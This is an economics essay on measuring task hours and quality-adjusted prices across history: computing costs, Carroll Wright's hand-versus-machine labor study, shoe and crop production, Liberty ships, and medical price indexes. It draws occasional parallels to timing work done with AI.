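The price of light also leaves out the user's own time. Someone in the house had to light, trim and clean candles and oil lamps. Fouquet follows the usual practice of setting household labor at zero, and his formula also ignores wear on the lamps. Leaving out household labor may be reasonable in a study of prices, but it would be a serious omission in a measure of task hours, which is supposed to record the work that disappeared when people could flip a switch.

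### From clerks to computers

Computing is harder to hold constant than light because people keep finding new things to do with it. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected price and performance data for 253 devices, from early calculators to modern computers. He measured how fast each could carry out standard tasks, using the speed of a person calculating by hand as the unit. That person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

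The earliest comparisons rely on tests of people. Burroughs, which made adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk using one could do in a minute and a half the listing and adding that otherwise took nine minutes. In Tokyo in 1946, a champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five contests, adding 50 numbers in 75 seconds on average, compared with the operator's 120. Nordhaus estimates that the champion was about four and a half times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, while users with only the lowest Japanese abacus license were about 10 percent faster than that person. When work is timed, whether it is done by hand or with AI, the result can depend more on who is using the tool than on the tool. Nordhaus considers his pre-1945 figures subject to large errors, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of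 three.

No single test could cover the whole period. Most early machines could only add, so Nordhaus compared the time they took to add. For computers from the Second World War to about 1975, he used a formula that also accounts for memory and the time needed to get data in and out. For later ones he used benchmarks, or standard sets of programs. To join one test to the next, researchers look for a machine that was tested on both. Coyle and Hampton (2023) continued the work in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. A Cisco server scored 83 on the 2006 version of a benchmark and 9.86 on the 2017 version, so they multiplied all scores on the 2017 version by 83/9.86, or about 8.4. This puts newer machines on the same scale as older ones and keeps the newer machines' relative speeds the same.

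Errors could build up over many such links, so Nordhaus had a colleague run a direct check. A Dell computer performed 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. This made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person calculating by hand, compared with the chained index's estimate of 410 billion. The two figures are close, but the check covers only arithmetic. Modern benchmarks include programs for face recognition and quantum physics, which clerks never did by hand. They also don't weight programs by economic importance, and the choice of programs affects the measured rate of improvement. On the same 30 personal computers, one popular benchmark showed performance per dollar improving by 24 percent a year and another by 38 percent.

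Computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since the days of manual calculation, depending on the standard used. Most of that spread comes from the choice of measure. According to a table in the paper, between 1850 and 2006 speed rose about 2 trillion-fold, while computing became 7 trillion times cheaper relative to prices in general and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. The last two figures differ by a factor of ten because wages rose about that much more than prices. Rising wages account for a much smaller part of the fall in the cost of computing relative to wages than they do for light, because computers improved so much faster than lighting.

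A million units of computation took 278 hours by hand. On the typical machine of 1900 to 1939, they cost what a worker earned in 31 hours, and by 2000 to 2006 they cost what a worker earned in about 30 billionths of a second. Almost all of the decline came after the Second World War. Nordhaus finds perhaps a tenfold improvement from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. His statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though the neighboring years fit nearly as well. Since 1945, performance per dollar has improved at a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year, so a given computation became about 36 percent cheaper each year.

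This history partly supports Karnofsky's advice to look for underlying factors that change regularly. Once electronic computers existed, their cost fell quickly for six decades, and extrapolating that trend would have worked fairly well. But the data up to 1939 showed slow progress and no sign of the rapid fall that followed. In *Seven centuries of energy services*, Fouquet and Pearson similarly caution against relying too much on past trends for long-run forecasts, because new technologies can appear and demand can reach its limit.

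### The gap from official prices

The US government adjusts computer prices for quality, mostly with hedonic methods, which estimate how much buyers pay for each feature. Its figures still show much slower progress than Nordhaus's. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, computer prices fell by 23 percent a year relative to prices in general from 1969 to 2004. Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 50 to 58 percent a year, depending on the period. These are again logarithmic rates. Over 35 years, computers would become about 3,000 times cheaper at the official rate, while computing would become about 40 million times cheaper at the low end of Nordhaus's range.

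Not all of this gap is an error in the official figures. Nordhaus points out that the government priced the parts and features of computers, and that its indexes contained no measure of performance. The government probably missed some progress as a result. But computation is only part of what a computer buyer pays for. In late 2005, a Dell desktop cost $809 and its processor cost $218. The rest went on the disk drive, ports, case, software and assembly, which hadn't become cheaper nearly as fast. Someone who bought a computer to type letters gained less than the fall in the price of arithmetic suggests, and the official index may have been closer to that person's gain.

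The price of computing power also leaves out whatever people need besides the machine. Nordhaus notes that an adding machine needed little more than a roll of paper, whereas modern computers depend on software, programming languages and networks. He doesn't include the cost of these or the improvements in them. This makes it hard to say how much labor computers saved. A machine can do a trillion additions in about five minutes, but only after someone has written a program and decided which numbers to add.

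### Why the gains did not bring equal growth

British consumers spent about 2 percent of GDP on lighting in the nineteenth century and have spent less than 1 percent since the 1950s, according to Fouquet. That limits how much even a very large error in the price of light can affect measured growth. If a deflator overstates the growth of lighting prices by 3.9 percent a year and lighting is 2 percent of the economy, measured growth comes out too low by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus suggested that the growth of real wages and output since the Industrial Revolution may have been significantly understated. For that to be true, statisticians must have made similar errors with many other goods. They may well have made them with transport or medicine, but Nordhaus chose light because the service is unusually easy to define, so it isn't a typical case.

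Spending is a poor guide to how much people benefited, however. Fouquet estimated how much more British consumers would have been willing to pay for their light than they actually paid. This benefit rose from about 1 percent of GDP in 1800 to 10 percent in 1900 and 13 percent in 1950, many times what they spent. It then declined as a share of GDP, even though light became another six times cheaper by the end of the century. Once people could read and work comfortably at night, further price drops benefited them less. The estimates depend on strong assumptions about how demand changes with income, as Fouquet acknowledges, but the pattern is plausible. We could not tell from the price of light alone that most of the benefit had already arrived by 1950.

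Computing followed the opposite pattern, with its price falling quickly while there was still too little of it to matter much to the economy. Computers, software and office equipment made up 0.1 percent of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3 percent in 2000. Nordhaus assumes, as a first approximation, that a type of capital contributes in proportion to its share, so the same rate of improvement contributed 23 times as much in 2000 as in 1945. He also estimates that the computing power available per hour of work rose from about one unit in the mid-twentieth century to about a trillion in 2005. Output per hour rose far less. People used the extra power for less and less valuable calculations, and he thinks the value of one more computation probably fell about as fast as its cost.

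Coyle and Hampton looked at the period since 2000 because productivity growth slowed in many countries in the mid-2000s, and slower progress in computing was a possible cause. They matched benchmark scores for processors with prices, and treated graphics chips, which do much of the work in AI, separately. Their tables use base-10 logarithms. Converted to ordinary percentages, the average yearly falls in price are:

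| Period | Computing on processors | Computing on graphics chips | Official chip price index |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% | 3% |

They conclude that computing costs began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s, about ten years too late to explain the productivity slowdown. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *21st century progress in computing*, puts the date at 2010. The argument is weaker for ordinary processors than either version suggests, because the yearly fall in their price roughly halved around 2005, just when productivity slowed. Still, a price drop of 19 percent a year is hard to call stagnation.

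The result after 2015 depends heavily on what share of computing people do on graphics chips, and Coyle and Hampton had no data on that. If the share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew by 10 percent a year, computing as a whole became about 4 percent cheaper each year from 2015 to 2022. If the share grew by 30 percent a year, computing became 17 percent cheaper each year. Both calculations use the same chips and prices.

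If computing kept getting cheaper while productivity growth slowed, something else must have held productivity back. Coyle and Hampton think it was the difficulty of reorganizing firms and making the other investments needed before computers raise productivity, much as in the J-curve. They measured the cost of computing and not what firms did with it, so their data support this explanation less well than the claim that computing kept getting cheaper.

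## What happened when the same goods were timed by hand and by machine?

Nordhaus worked from prices, which could only set an upper limit on the hours of work that went into a lumen-hour. In the 1890s, the US Department of Labor, a small agency that later became the BLS, counted hours directly. Its agents chose hundreds of specific products, found one producer who made each by hand and another who used powered machinery, and recorded how long every step took. Their report, *Hand and Machine Labor* (1899), is the closest precedent for timing the same pencil in different years. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) write in *Digitizing Carroll D. Wright's "Hand and Machine Labor" Study* that the report was so complicated that for more than a century people used it only for anecdotes.

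### Why Congress ordered the study

In 1889 the economist David Wells blamed labor-saving inventions for many of the strikes of the time. Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, had already collected some examples of what machines could do. One worker with hand tools could turn and fit one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with specialized machines finished between 125 and 150. According to *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019), Congress asked Wright in 1894 for a full investigation of how machinery affected labor and the cost of production. It wanted the work done soon because the factory managers who still remembered the old methods were "fast passing away". Anyone who wants to record how long office work takes without AI will likewise need to do so while people still remember working that way.

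The investigation took five years, and its report filled almost 1,600 pages. It covered 672 pairs of producers: 626 in manufacturing, 27 in agriculture, 10 in mining and quarrying, and 9 in transportation. The products were specified exactly. One was 50 dozen triangular saw files, each four inches long and with a stated taper.

For both producers in a pair, the agents listed every operation in order, with the tools, the source of power, and each worker's hours and earnings. They watched the work or used written records, and went back when they found inconsistencies. To catch errors, they usually collected two reports on each method from places far apart, and published the better one. They also matched each hand operation to the machine operations that did the same job, so later researchers could compare single steps as well as whole products.

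Atack, Margo and Rhode (2022), in *Mechanization Takes Command?*, report that the agents found a hand producer from the 1890s for only a quarter of the products. For the rest, the agents searched old records, one of them from 1813, and in a few cases went abroad. The hand figures are on average about three decades older than the machine figures, so most pairs compare two periods as well as two methods.

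The two producers in a pair also made very different quantities, which the agents converted to an amount customary in the trade. For example, six men at one plant made a batch of 300 steel garden rakes, and the agents divided the men's times by 25 to get the time for a dozen. Cutting the iron to size took an hour for the whole batch, so it appears in the report as 2 minutes and 24 seconds.

### A hundred pairs of shoes

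One of the products was 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes in calf leather. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time and Labor Costs in Manufacturing 100 Pairs of Shoes, 1923* (1924) reprints the full table. In 1863, a 36-year-old shoemaker working alone made one pair in 72 operations. The agents multiplied his times by 100, which gave 1,831 hours and 40 minutes, or a little over 18 hours a pair. In 1895, a factory with 371 workers made 1,500 pairs in 173 operations, 80 of which used steam power. Scaled down to 100 pairs, their labor came to 236 hours and 6 minutes, or about 2 hours and 22 minutes a pair, less than a seventh of the shoemaker's time.

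The time saved varied greatly from step to step. Sewing the outsoles to the welts, the leather strips that join the sole to the upper, took 150 hours by hand and a little over 5 hours by machine. Finishing the uppers hardly got faster. The shoemaker spent 16 hours and 40 minutes blacking, cleaning and polishing them, and the factory's workers, who also used brushes and cloths, spent about 16 hours and 20 minutes on much the same work. Timing only one of these steps would have given a badly wrong estimate of the time saved on the whole shoe.

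The factory's total includes the time of people who didn't work on the shoes themselves, which fits the definition of task hours. For every 100 pairs, the agents counted 40 minutes each for a machinist, the engineer who ran the steam engine and a night watchman, plus the time of the foremen and the men who fired the boiler.

The factory's total leaves out some work that had moved to other firms. Before cutting any leather, the shoemaker spent 91 hours and 40 minutes per 100 pairs getting the fit right. The factory skipped this step and bought ready-made lasts, the wooden forms on which workers shape a shoe, in standard sizes from specialist suppliers. The pencil factory's hours similarly fell when it began to buy its graphite cores.

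The table lists the shoemaker's 91 hours and 40 minutes as measuring feet, cutting patterns and fitting lasts to measure, with lasts among the tools, though Atack and colleagues describe the hours as time spent carving lasts. Much of this work therefore disappeared when customers accepted standard sizes, and only part of it can have moved to the last makers. A factory also used each last for thousands of pairs, so its total probably leaves out few hours per 100 pairs. Without the 91 hours and 40 minutes in the shoemaker's total, the factory is still 7.4 times as fast, compared with 7.8 times before. The change in fit is harder to adjust for, since a shoe in a standard size isn't quite the same product as one made for a particular foot.

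### The average over hundreds of products

To summarize all the manufactured goods, Atack and colleagues divided machine time by hand time for each product, took the logarithm, and averaged the results. With logarithms, a halving of time for one product cancels a doubling for another. The average was −1.96, and e^−1.96 is 0.14, so the typical product took about a seventh as long by machine as by hand, and the shoes were close to that.

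They also worked out what had become of individual tasks. The table below gives averages over 610 products.

| What happened to the task | Share of hand tasks | Share of hand time | Share of machine tasks | Share of machine time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dropped | 4% | 3% | – | – |
| Matched one to one | 67% | 60% | 46% | 56% |
| Split, merged or both | 28% | 37% | 21% | 28% |
| New | – | – | 33% | 16% |

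Tasks with a single counterpart took on average 18 percent of their former time. In the 2022 paper, hand operations that a factory had combined into one took only 6.5 percent. For instance, a shoemaker needed two operations and two kinds of awl to attach the outsole and lock the shank in place, whereas a heavy-duty sewing machine did both in one operation. Looking only for old tasks that survive intact therefore misses some of the largest savings.

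A third of the tasks in machine production were new, though most were short and together they took 16 percent of the time. Engineers and firemen did 15 percent of the new tasks. Another 20 percent or so were supervising, inspecting, packing and similar work, which the factory needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished product. Leaving out new tasks would make the savings look too large. If a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 by machine, about 2 of the 14 would be new work. Without those 2 hours, machine production would look more than eight times as fast as hand production, when it was really about seven times as fast. The equivalent with AI is the time people spend writing instructions and checking the output.

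Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labor on balance, because the share of machine time spent on new tasks was five times larger than the share of hand time spent on dropped tasks. This argument is weaker than it looks, since hand production took far more time in total. In the 100-hour example, factories dropped 3 hours of work and added about 2, though this is only a rough check because averages over many products don't multiply exactly. Their broader point about employment is much stronger. The manufacturing workforce grew enormously over the century because output rose by far more than hours per unit fell.

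### How much of the gain came from steam?

Steam engines were the obvious explanation for the savings, and Wright's data allow a test, because factories used steam for some tasks and not for others. Atack and colleagues took 4,257 tasks that matched one to one and fitted the equation

ln(machine time) − ln(hand time) = product effect + γ × steam + δ × water + error

Here steam equals 1 if the task gained steam power in the move to machine production and 0 if its power source stayed the same, and water is defined the same way. The product effect covers anything that sped up all the factory's tasks for that product, such as the factory's size. So γ measures how much more time was saved on tasks that gained steam power than on tasks for the same product whose power source stayed the same.

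The estimate of γ for steam was −1.13, which means a task with steam took roughly a third of the time (e^−1.13 ≈ 0.32) it would have taken if it had sped up only as much as the unpowered tasks around it. The estimate for water power was −0.35, a time saving of about 30 percent. Water power was less reliable than steam because the flow of water changed with the seasons.

Steam may not have caused the whole difference. Factory owners may have put machines where handwork was unusually slow, and those tasks might have sped up anyway. When Atack and colleagues also accounted for how long each task had taken by hand, the steam estimate shrank to −0.84, which still means steam cut the time by more than half.

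The 2022 paper asks what share of the total gain came from powered machinery. It uses 4,405 matched steps, including ones that factories had split or merged, and treats steam and water together. Power had an estimated effect of −1.037, 55.2 percent of the steps used it, and the average change in the logarithm of time was −1.761. The share is therefore

(1.037 × 0.552) / 1.761 = 0.325

or about a third. This is a third on a logarithmic scale. In ordinary terms, the steps became 5.8 times as fast, which breaks down into a factor of about 1.8 from powered machinery and a factor of about 3.3 from everything else.

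To account for owners choosing which tasks to mechanize, Atack and colleagues gave a specialist in the history of technology a list of words describing the hand operations, such as "cutting", "sewing" and "overseeing". Without consulting the study, the specialist marked the activities that machines could have done to some extent by the end of the nineteenth century. The economists then used only the differences in power use that these marks predicted. The estimated effect fell to −0.749 and the share to 23.5 percent, though the margin of error includes the first estimate.

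An earlier draft, *'Mechanization Takes Command'* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2020), used somewhat different data and measures. It attributed 20 to 28 percent of the gain to powered machinery with the simple method and 30 to 33 percent with the corrected one. The correction raised the estimate in the draft but lowered it in the published paper. A range of a quarter to a third is reasonable, but the data can't support anything more precise. In every version, powered machinery explains less than half of the gain.

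Part of the rest came from dividing the work among more people. The typical worker performed two of the listed tasks in hand production and one in machine production. In a less rigorous calculation, Atack and colleagues attribute about 16 percent of the gain to this division of labor, roughly half as much as to power. Producing in large volumes accounts for another 2 percent. These results suggest that timing one person on one task, with and without a new tool, measures only part of the labor the tool can eventually save. The total hours spent on a finished product also reflect the savings from reorganizing the work, once firms have done it.

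### Why Wright could not add it up

Wright wrote in 1900 that "no aggregation can be made" from his results, although he thought a summary would be extremely valuable. He had thousands of operations and no practical way to calculate with them. Computers can now average the results, but the average isn't a national figure because it gives a product that employed a few dozen people the same weight as one that employed tens of thousands.

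The products and factories were not a random sample either. Wright wanted to compare old-fashioned handwork with the most modern machine methods, so his factories were probably better than average. Atack and colleagues checked the study's gain against estimates for manufacturing as a whole. To match it, output per worker would have had to grow by about 1.8 percent a year throughout the nineteenth century, or sixfold over the hundred years. They roughly estimate that it actually grew by 1.5 percent a year, or four-and-a-half-fold. The two figures are fairly close, considering how differently they were calculated, though only the timing of specific goods showed which steps had changed.

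The agents counted only direct labor and its supervision, so the study leaves out the hours of the people who built the steam engines, mined the coal or tanned the leather. Researchers can't estimate those hours from the study either, because it contains no prices or revenues.

Scaling the hours to a standard quantity is also artificial. Multiplying the time for one pair of shoes by 100 may overstate the hours, because a shoemaker with an order for 100 pairs might have saved time by cutting all the leather at once. A factory with an order for only 100 pairs would have left most of its 371 workers idle. Atack and colleagues warn that the number of workers and the way they organized the work may not suit the standard quantity, especially for hand producers.

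For 63 percent of the 4,405 matched steps, the agents judged the machine-made product better than the handmade one, and for 6 percent they judged it worse. Many people at the time believed that machine-made goods were worse, so the agents had looked for factory products that were as good as the handmade ones.

The hours differed in the skill they required. The shoemaker could make a whole shoe, while the factory employed both skilled stitchers at $3.50 a day and people at 75 cents. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2023) use the same study to argue that powered machinery caused a loss of skill among factory workers, a change that is hidden when every hour is counted equally.

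### Shoes and cars in later years

BLS continued to time shoemaking. For its 1923 study, it obtained 43 detailed reports from factories in nine states and compared one New England factory's figures with the same factory's figures from 1916.

| Year | Producer | Hours per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| 1863 | One shoemaker | 1,832 |
| 1895 | A factory | 236 |
| 1916 | A New England factory | about 143 |
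| 1923 | The same New England factory | 107 |

The last two rows leave out watchmen and power-house staff, but this explains little of the drop because those jobs took only about three hours per 100 pairs in 1895. Differences in shoe style may matter more. In 1923, another New England factory took about 129 hours for a different men's shoe, a fifth more than the first factory, which is a good reason to follow the same factory and the same shoe.

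At the first factory, hours fell by 25.1 percent between 1916 and 1923, but the labor cost of the shoes rose by 48.5 percent, because pay per hour roughly doubled. Someone tracking the cost would have concluded that shoes had become harder to make.

Many factories in 1923 bought heels and other leather parts from specialist firms, so BLS collected times from those firms and added the average to the factory's own time. At the second factory, bought-in parts accounted for about 6.5 percent of the time.

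The timing methods were less uniform. About 65 percent of the factories had workers write down how long they spent on each batch, 17 percent used their own records, and 10 percent had someone time the work with a stopwatch. The rest calculated the time from pay. If a worker got 35 cents for a case of 36 pairs and usually earned 70 cents an hour, the factory counted the case as half an hour of work.

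In the car industry, hours per vehicle became a common way to compare plants. Bought-in parts can distort this count too. Cars also change much more over time than shoes or wheat do, so comparing hours across many years requires correcting for what each car contains.

### Two centuries of wheat and corn

Farming has the longest record of hours per unit. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Labor Used to Produce Field Crops*, published in 1964, gives these figures for the United States:

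| Hours per 100 bushels | About 1800 | About 1840 | About 1880 | About 1900 | 1960–63 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Wheat | 373 | 233 | 152 | 108 | 12 |
| Corn | 344 | 276 | 180 | 147 | 11 |

Wright compared two methods, whereas these figures describe the average farm, so they also depend on how many farmers had adopted a new method. For harvesting, the department estimated the hours per acre for each method and weighted them by the share of the land on which farmers used it:

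average hours = (share using method 1 × its hours) + (share using method 2 × its hours) + …

Peanuts and rice show why the weights matter. Farmers harvested 20 percent of the peanut crop with combines in 1950 and 76 percent by 1959. Between the early 1950s and the early 1960s, the average time per acre of peanuts fell from 36.4 hours to 22.3. Rice farmers already used combines for 86 percent of their crop in 1950, and their time per acre fell only from 14.5 hours to 12.5. A similar series for AI would need to measure how much of the work people do with AI, as well as how much time AI saves them on that work.

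Hours per bushel also depend on the yield per acre. *Grain Production, 1840–60 and 1900–10* points out that plowing and sowing an acre take about the same labor whatever the yield. In the nineteenth century, wheat and corn yields barely changed, so nearly all the improvement came from faster work. Between 1900 and the early 1960s, the hours needed for an acre of corn fell from 38 to 7 while the yield rose from 26 bushels to 62. Faster work cut the labor per bushel by a factor of about 5.4 and higher yields cut it by a factor of about 2.4, which together make a 13-fold reduction. Tobacco growers spent more time on each acre in the early 1960s than in the 1910s, but yields more than doubled, so the hours per 100 pounds fell from 44 to 27.

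The USDA Economic Research Service credits the higher yields to fertilizers, pesticides and better crop varieties. The table leaves out the many hours that chemical workers and tractor builders put into these crops. The series also leaves out the time farmers spent repairing machinery, keeping records and making business trips. By the early 1960s an acre of wheat took only 2.9 hours of fieldwork, so even a small amount of this other work would have added noticeably to the total.

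A later compilation by Acquaye, Alston and Pardey, *Labor hours per unit of production and related factors, by commodity*, extends the record to 1986 and includes milk, eggs and meat. Updating such a series requires separate estimates for each product, region and method, and the expense may be why it ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Agriculture, Forestry, Fishing and Hunting* has an index of hours in oilseed and grain farming from 1987 to 2024. The index covers all workers, including unpaid family members, but it combines wheat, corn, soybeans and other crops, so it can't be used to work out how many hours a bushel of wheat takes.

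## How can a task stay fixed when its quality changes?

Researchers could directly compare the hours it took to produce a bushel of wheat in 1840 and in 1960 because the wheat was similar enough. Most products change more than that. If a law office used to spend four hours on a lease and now spends two, the lawyers may have found a better method or stopped checking the clauses. If they still spend four hours, the lease may have become much better.

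*Quality adjustment* separates a change in what people produce from a change in its price or in the hours it takes. If h is the hours per unit and q is the quality compared with a base year, quality-adjusted hours are h/q. Suppose a translation takes 20 percent fewer hours but is only 80 percent as good. Both h and q have fallen to 0.8 of their old values, so adjusted hours haven't changed. This calculation requires someone to decide what "80 percent as good" means.

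### The Liberty ships

Even a standard design doesn't guarantee a constant product. During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels that followed essentially the same plans. Hours per ship fell rapidly, and economists came to treat the yards as a classic case of learning by doing. They often describe such learning with the equation

ln h = a − b ln N

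where N is the number of ships built so far. If b were 0.32, for example, hours would fall by about 20 percent each time N doubled.

Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used wartime records from the National Archives to compile new data on the yards' investment and the quality of their ships. He found that the estimated rate of learning depends on whether the calculation includes investment. If yards add equipment while they gain experience, leaving equipment out of the equation overstates the effect of experience. In the invented example, if equipment accounted for half of b, learning alone would cut hours by only about 10 percent per doubling. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the measured productivity gain by building lower-quality ships.

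Only the loss of quality distorts a record of task hours. A crane that saves labor really does reduce those hours, even if it distorts estimates of learning, but a worse ship is a different product. If hours per ship halved and the ships lasted 10 percent fewer years, hours per year of service would fall by 44 percent instead of 50. Someone who relied on the plans would miss the drop in quality, because plans specify a ship's dimensions and engines but not how carefully each welder works.

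### Comparing only what stayed the same

The simplest way to hold quality constant is to compare only products that haven't changed. A statistician finds the same model of washing machine in both years and ignores all the others. Someone recording hours could similarly compare the time spent on an identical lease in both years.

Hospital bills show how quickly unchanged items become scarce. Cutler, McClellan, Newhouse and colleagues studied the price of treating heart attacks in *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998) and extended their data in *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (2001). For the later paper, they tried to match the items on patients' bills at a large teaching hospital across years. They could match 98 percent of charges from one year to the next, but only 42 percent over five years and 27 percent over eleven. Many items had merely received new billing codes or had a close equivalent.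 Allowing for these raised the eleven-year figure to 78 percent, but someone had to judge which items were equivalent.

Comparing neighboring years and multiplying the changes together keeps the match rate high, but it misses the gain from switching to a new item. Price indexes missed this kind of gain when households replaced candles with newer kinds of lighting.

Items can also keep their names while their contents change. In an early draft of the heart attack study, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1996) note that a pint of blood came with more screening tests than it used to. A day in the hospital likewise included more intensive nursing and monitoring in 1990 than in 1980. Anyone measuring the labor hours in "one day of hospital care" would have seen them rise and might have concluded that hospitals were becoming less efficient.

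### Estimating what each feature adds

The hedonic methods behind official computer prices let statisticians compare models that differ. They rely on a *hedonic regression*:

ln p = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + δₜ + ε

Here p is the price of one model in year t, the x's are its features, α is a constant, and ε is whatever the equation doesn't explain. The IMF's manual on producer prices uses the example of television sets, with screen size, stereo sound and text retrieval as the features. Each β estimates how much more a set costs if it has more of one feature and the others are unchanged. If x₁ is screen size in inches and β₁ is 0.03, an extra inch adds about 3 percent to the price. δₜ gives the change in price since the base year for a set with the same features. According to Triplett's *Handbook on Hedonic Indexes and Quality Adjustments in Price Indexes* (2004), several OECD countries use the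 method prominently for information technology, and statisticians also apply it to housing.

The same equation can use hours instead of prices. Suppose a consulting firm's market reports took 10 hours and covered five countries in 2024, and now take 8 hours and cover eight countries. If each extra country adds 0.06 to the logarithm of hours, the three new countries add 0.18. The logarithm of hours has fallen by 0.22, so it would have fallen by 0.40 if coverage had stayed the same. That is a 33 percent drop in hours, compared with 20 percent before the adjustment.

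However, the coefficients in an hours regression reflect how much work another country takes, whereas those in a price regression reflect what buyers pay for it. AI could make these very different. If software can add a country in seconds, the firm might cover fifty, and the 2024 coefficient would make the report look much better even if clients read about only five. A coefficient estimated from new reports would be close to zero, so extra countries would add almost nothing to measured quality, even if clients wanted them.

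A regression also can't adjust for features that nobody recorded. Counting the countries a report covers is easy, but finding its errors may take hours. Prices don't always reflect value either. An expensive heart attack treatment could be worth less to patients than a cheap one, because insured patients don't pay the full cost of their care and doctors' interests may differ from theirs. Cutler and colleagues rejected hedonic methods in this case for that reason.

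### Pricing a heart attack by its result

Patients want to survive a heart attack and care little about how many procedures the hospital performs. Cutler and colleagues therefore compared the cost of treatment with how long patients lived. In the 2001 paper, they used records of roughly 225,000 heart attacks a year among older Americans covered by Medicare, the public insurance program.

Between 1984 and 1994, Medicare's average spending in the year after a heart attack rose from $11,483 to $18,165, adjusted for inflation. Much of the increase came from more intensive treatment. The share of patients who received only drugs, counseling and monitoring fell from 89 to 53 percent, while more patients had surgery or procedures to open blocked arteries. Life expectancy after a heart attack rose from five years to six.

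To compare the extra life with the extra cost, the economists had to put a dollar value on a year of life. They chose $25,000, a cautious figure for people who were old and had already had a heart attack. After discounting future years at 3 percent, the added life was worth $21,597. They subtracted the extra $6,682 in spending and divided the remainder by $107,000, the discounted cost of supporting an older person for the original five years:

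index in 1994 = 1 − (21,597 − 6,682) / 107,000 ≈ 0.86

The quality-adjusted price of heart attack care therefore fell by about 14 percent in ten years, or 1.5 percent a year. The official index for all medical care rose 3.4 percent a year faster than general inflation over about the same period. The 1998 article, which used survival data that mostly ended in 1991, estimated the decline at about 1 percent a year.

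How fast the price fell depends heavily on the value assigned to a year of life. At $10,000 the price fell by 0.2 percent a year, and at $100,000 by 13.7 percent. The direction is much more certain, because the price falls as long as a year of life is worth more than about $7,700.

Treatment may not have caused the whole extra year of life. Cutler and colleagues cite a review of clinical studies that attributes about 60 percent of the fall in early deaths between 1975 and 1995 to changes in immediate treatment. If treatment caused 60 percent of the gain in life expectancy, the life it added would be worth about $13,000, still nearly twice the added cost. The 1996 draft tested this by subtracting the gains in life expectancy and the increases in spending among older people in general, which cut the net benefit between 1984 and 1991 from about $11,000 to $5,000 per patient. In *Are Medical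 Care Prices Still Declining?*, Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020) compared several methods across many conditions and found that one based on utility theory, the approach behind the heart attack index, gave the most robust and accurate results.

A record of task hours can't use this calculation directly, because hours of work can't be subtracted from years of life. Dividing hours by years of life could also mislead. In the study, spending per year of remaining life rose by about a third, from roughly $2,300 to $3,000, even though the extra treatment was well worth its cost. That ratio is misleading because it includes the five years that patients could already expect in 1984. It is therefore safer to report hours and survival separately. The study doesn't show how hours changed. They could have risen or fallen, since patients had more procedures but spent fewer days in the hospital.

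### Cataracts and easier cases

A cataract is a clouding of the eye's lens. Surgeons treat it by removing the lens, and since the late 1970s they have increasingly replaced it with an artificial one. In *Measuring the Value of Cataract Surgery*, Shapiro, Shapiro and Wilcox (2001) estimated the resources a typical operation used, expressed as a multiple of the cost of one night in a hospital.

| Year | Nights in the hospital | Hospital or clinic resources, including nights | Surgeon's input |
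|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1969 | 3 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 1972 | 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1979 | 1 for half of patients | 3.25 | 1.0 |
| 1985 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 1994 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

These are rough estimates, and Shapiro and colleagues admit that they set the surgeon's input somewhat arbitrarily. They multiplied the quantities by official price indexes for hospital and physician services to get the cost of a whole operation. From 1969 to 1994, that cost fell by 1.7 percent a year relative to consumer prices, or by about a third. They also built an index that imitates the official method, which tracks the price of a hospital night and of a doctor's services but doesn't account for patients needing fewer nights. That index rose 3.9 percent a year, so the operation appeared to become 2.6 times as expensive.

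Resources per operation fell by nearly three quarters over the same 25 years, much more than the cost did, because hospital prices rose faster than inflation. Between 1985 and 1994, resource use fell slightly while the cost rose 3.5 percent a year. Hours would probably have followed resource use more closely than they followed cost, which is a reason to record hours directly.

None of these figures is adjusted for better results. Shapiro and colleagues wanted to define the product as restored vision, but they lacked the data to value it, partly because the patients had changed. As surgery became safer and less unpleasant, people had it earlier. In Aarhus, Denmark, the share of operated eyes that had vision of 20/200 or worse before surgery, the American threshold for legal blindness, fell from 69 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1992. In one Minnesota county, the rate of cataract surgery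 among people over 65 nearly quadrupled between 1980 and 1994.

A patient who can still see fairly well gains less on the day of the operation than one who is nearly blind. Measuring vision just before and after surgery could therefore show a shrinking benefit even as the operation improved. Much of the benefit comes later, because the patient avoids years of worsening sight.

The same thing could happen with office work. If AI makes legal memos cheap, clients may start ordering them for simple questions they used to settle with a phone call. The average memo would then take less time partly because the average question had become easier. To avoid this, a record of task hours has to specify the case as well as the product, for example by giving lawyers the same set of questions every year.

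Statistical agencies can adopt part of this approach without valuing health. Shapiro and colleagues recommended pricing whatever treatment patients with a given diagnosis currently receive. In an article for the Bureau of Economic Analysis, Smith describes an index by Ana Aizcorbe and Nicole Nestoriak that treats all the care for a disease as one product. Such an index captures a shift to a cheaper treatment, but on its own it can't show whether patients did better.

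### A standard the output must pass

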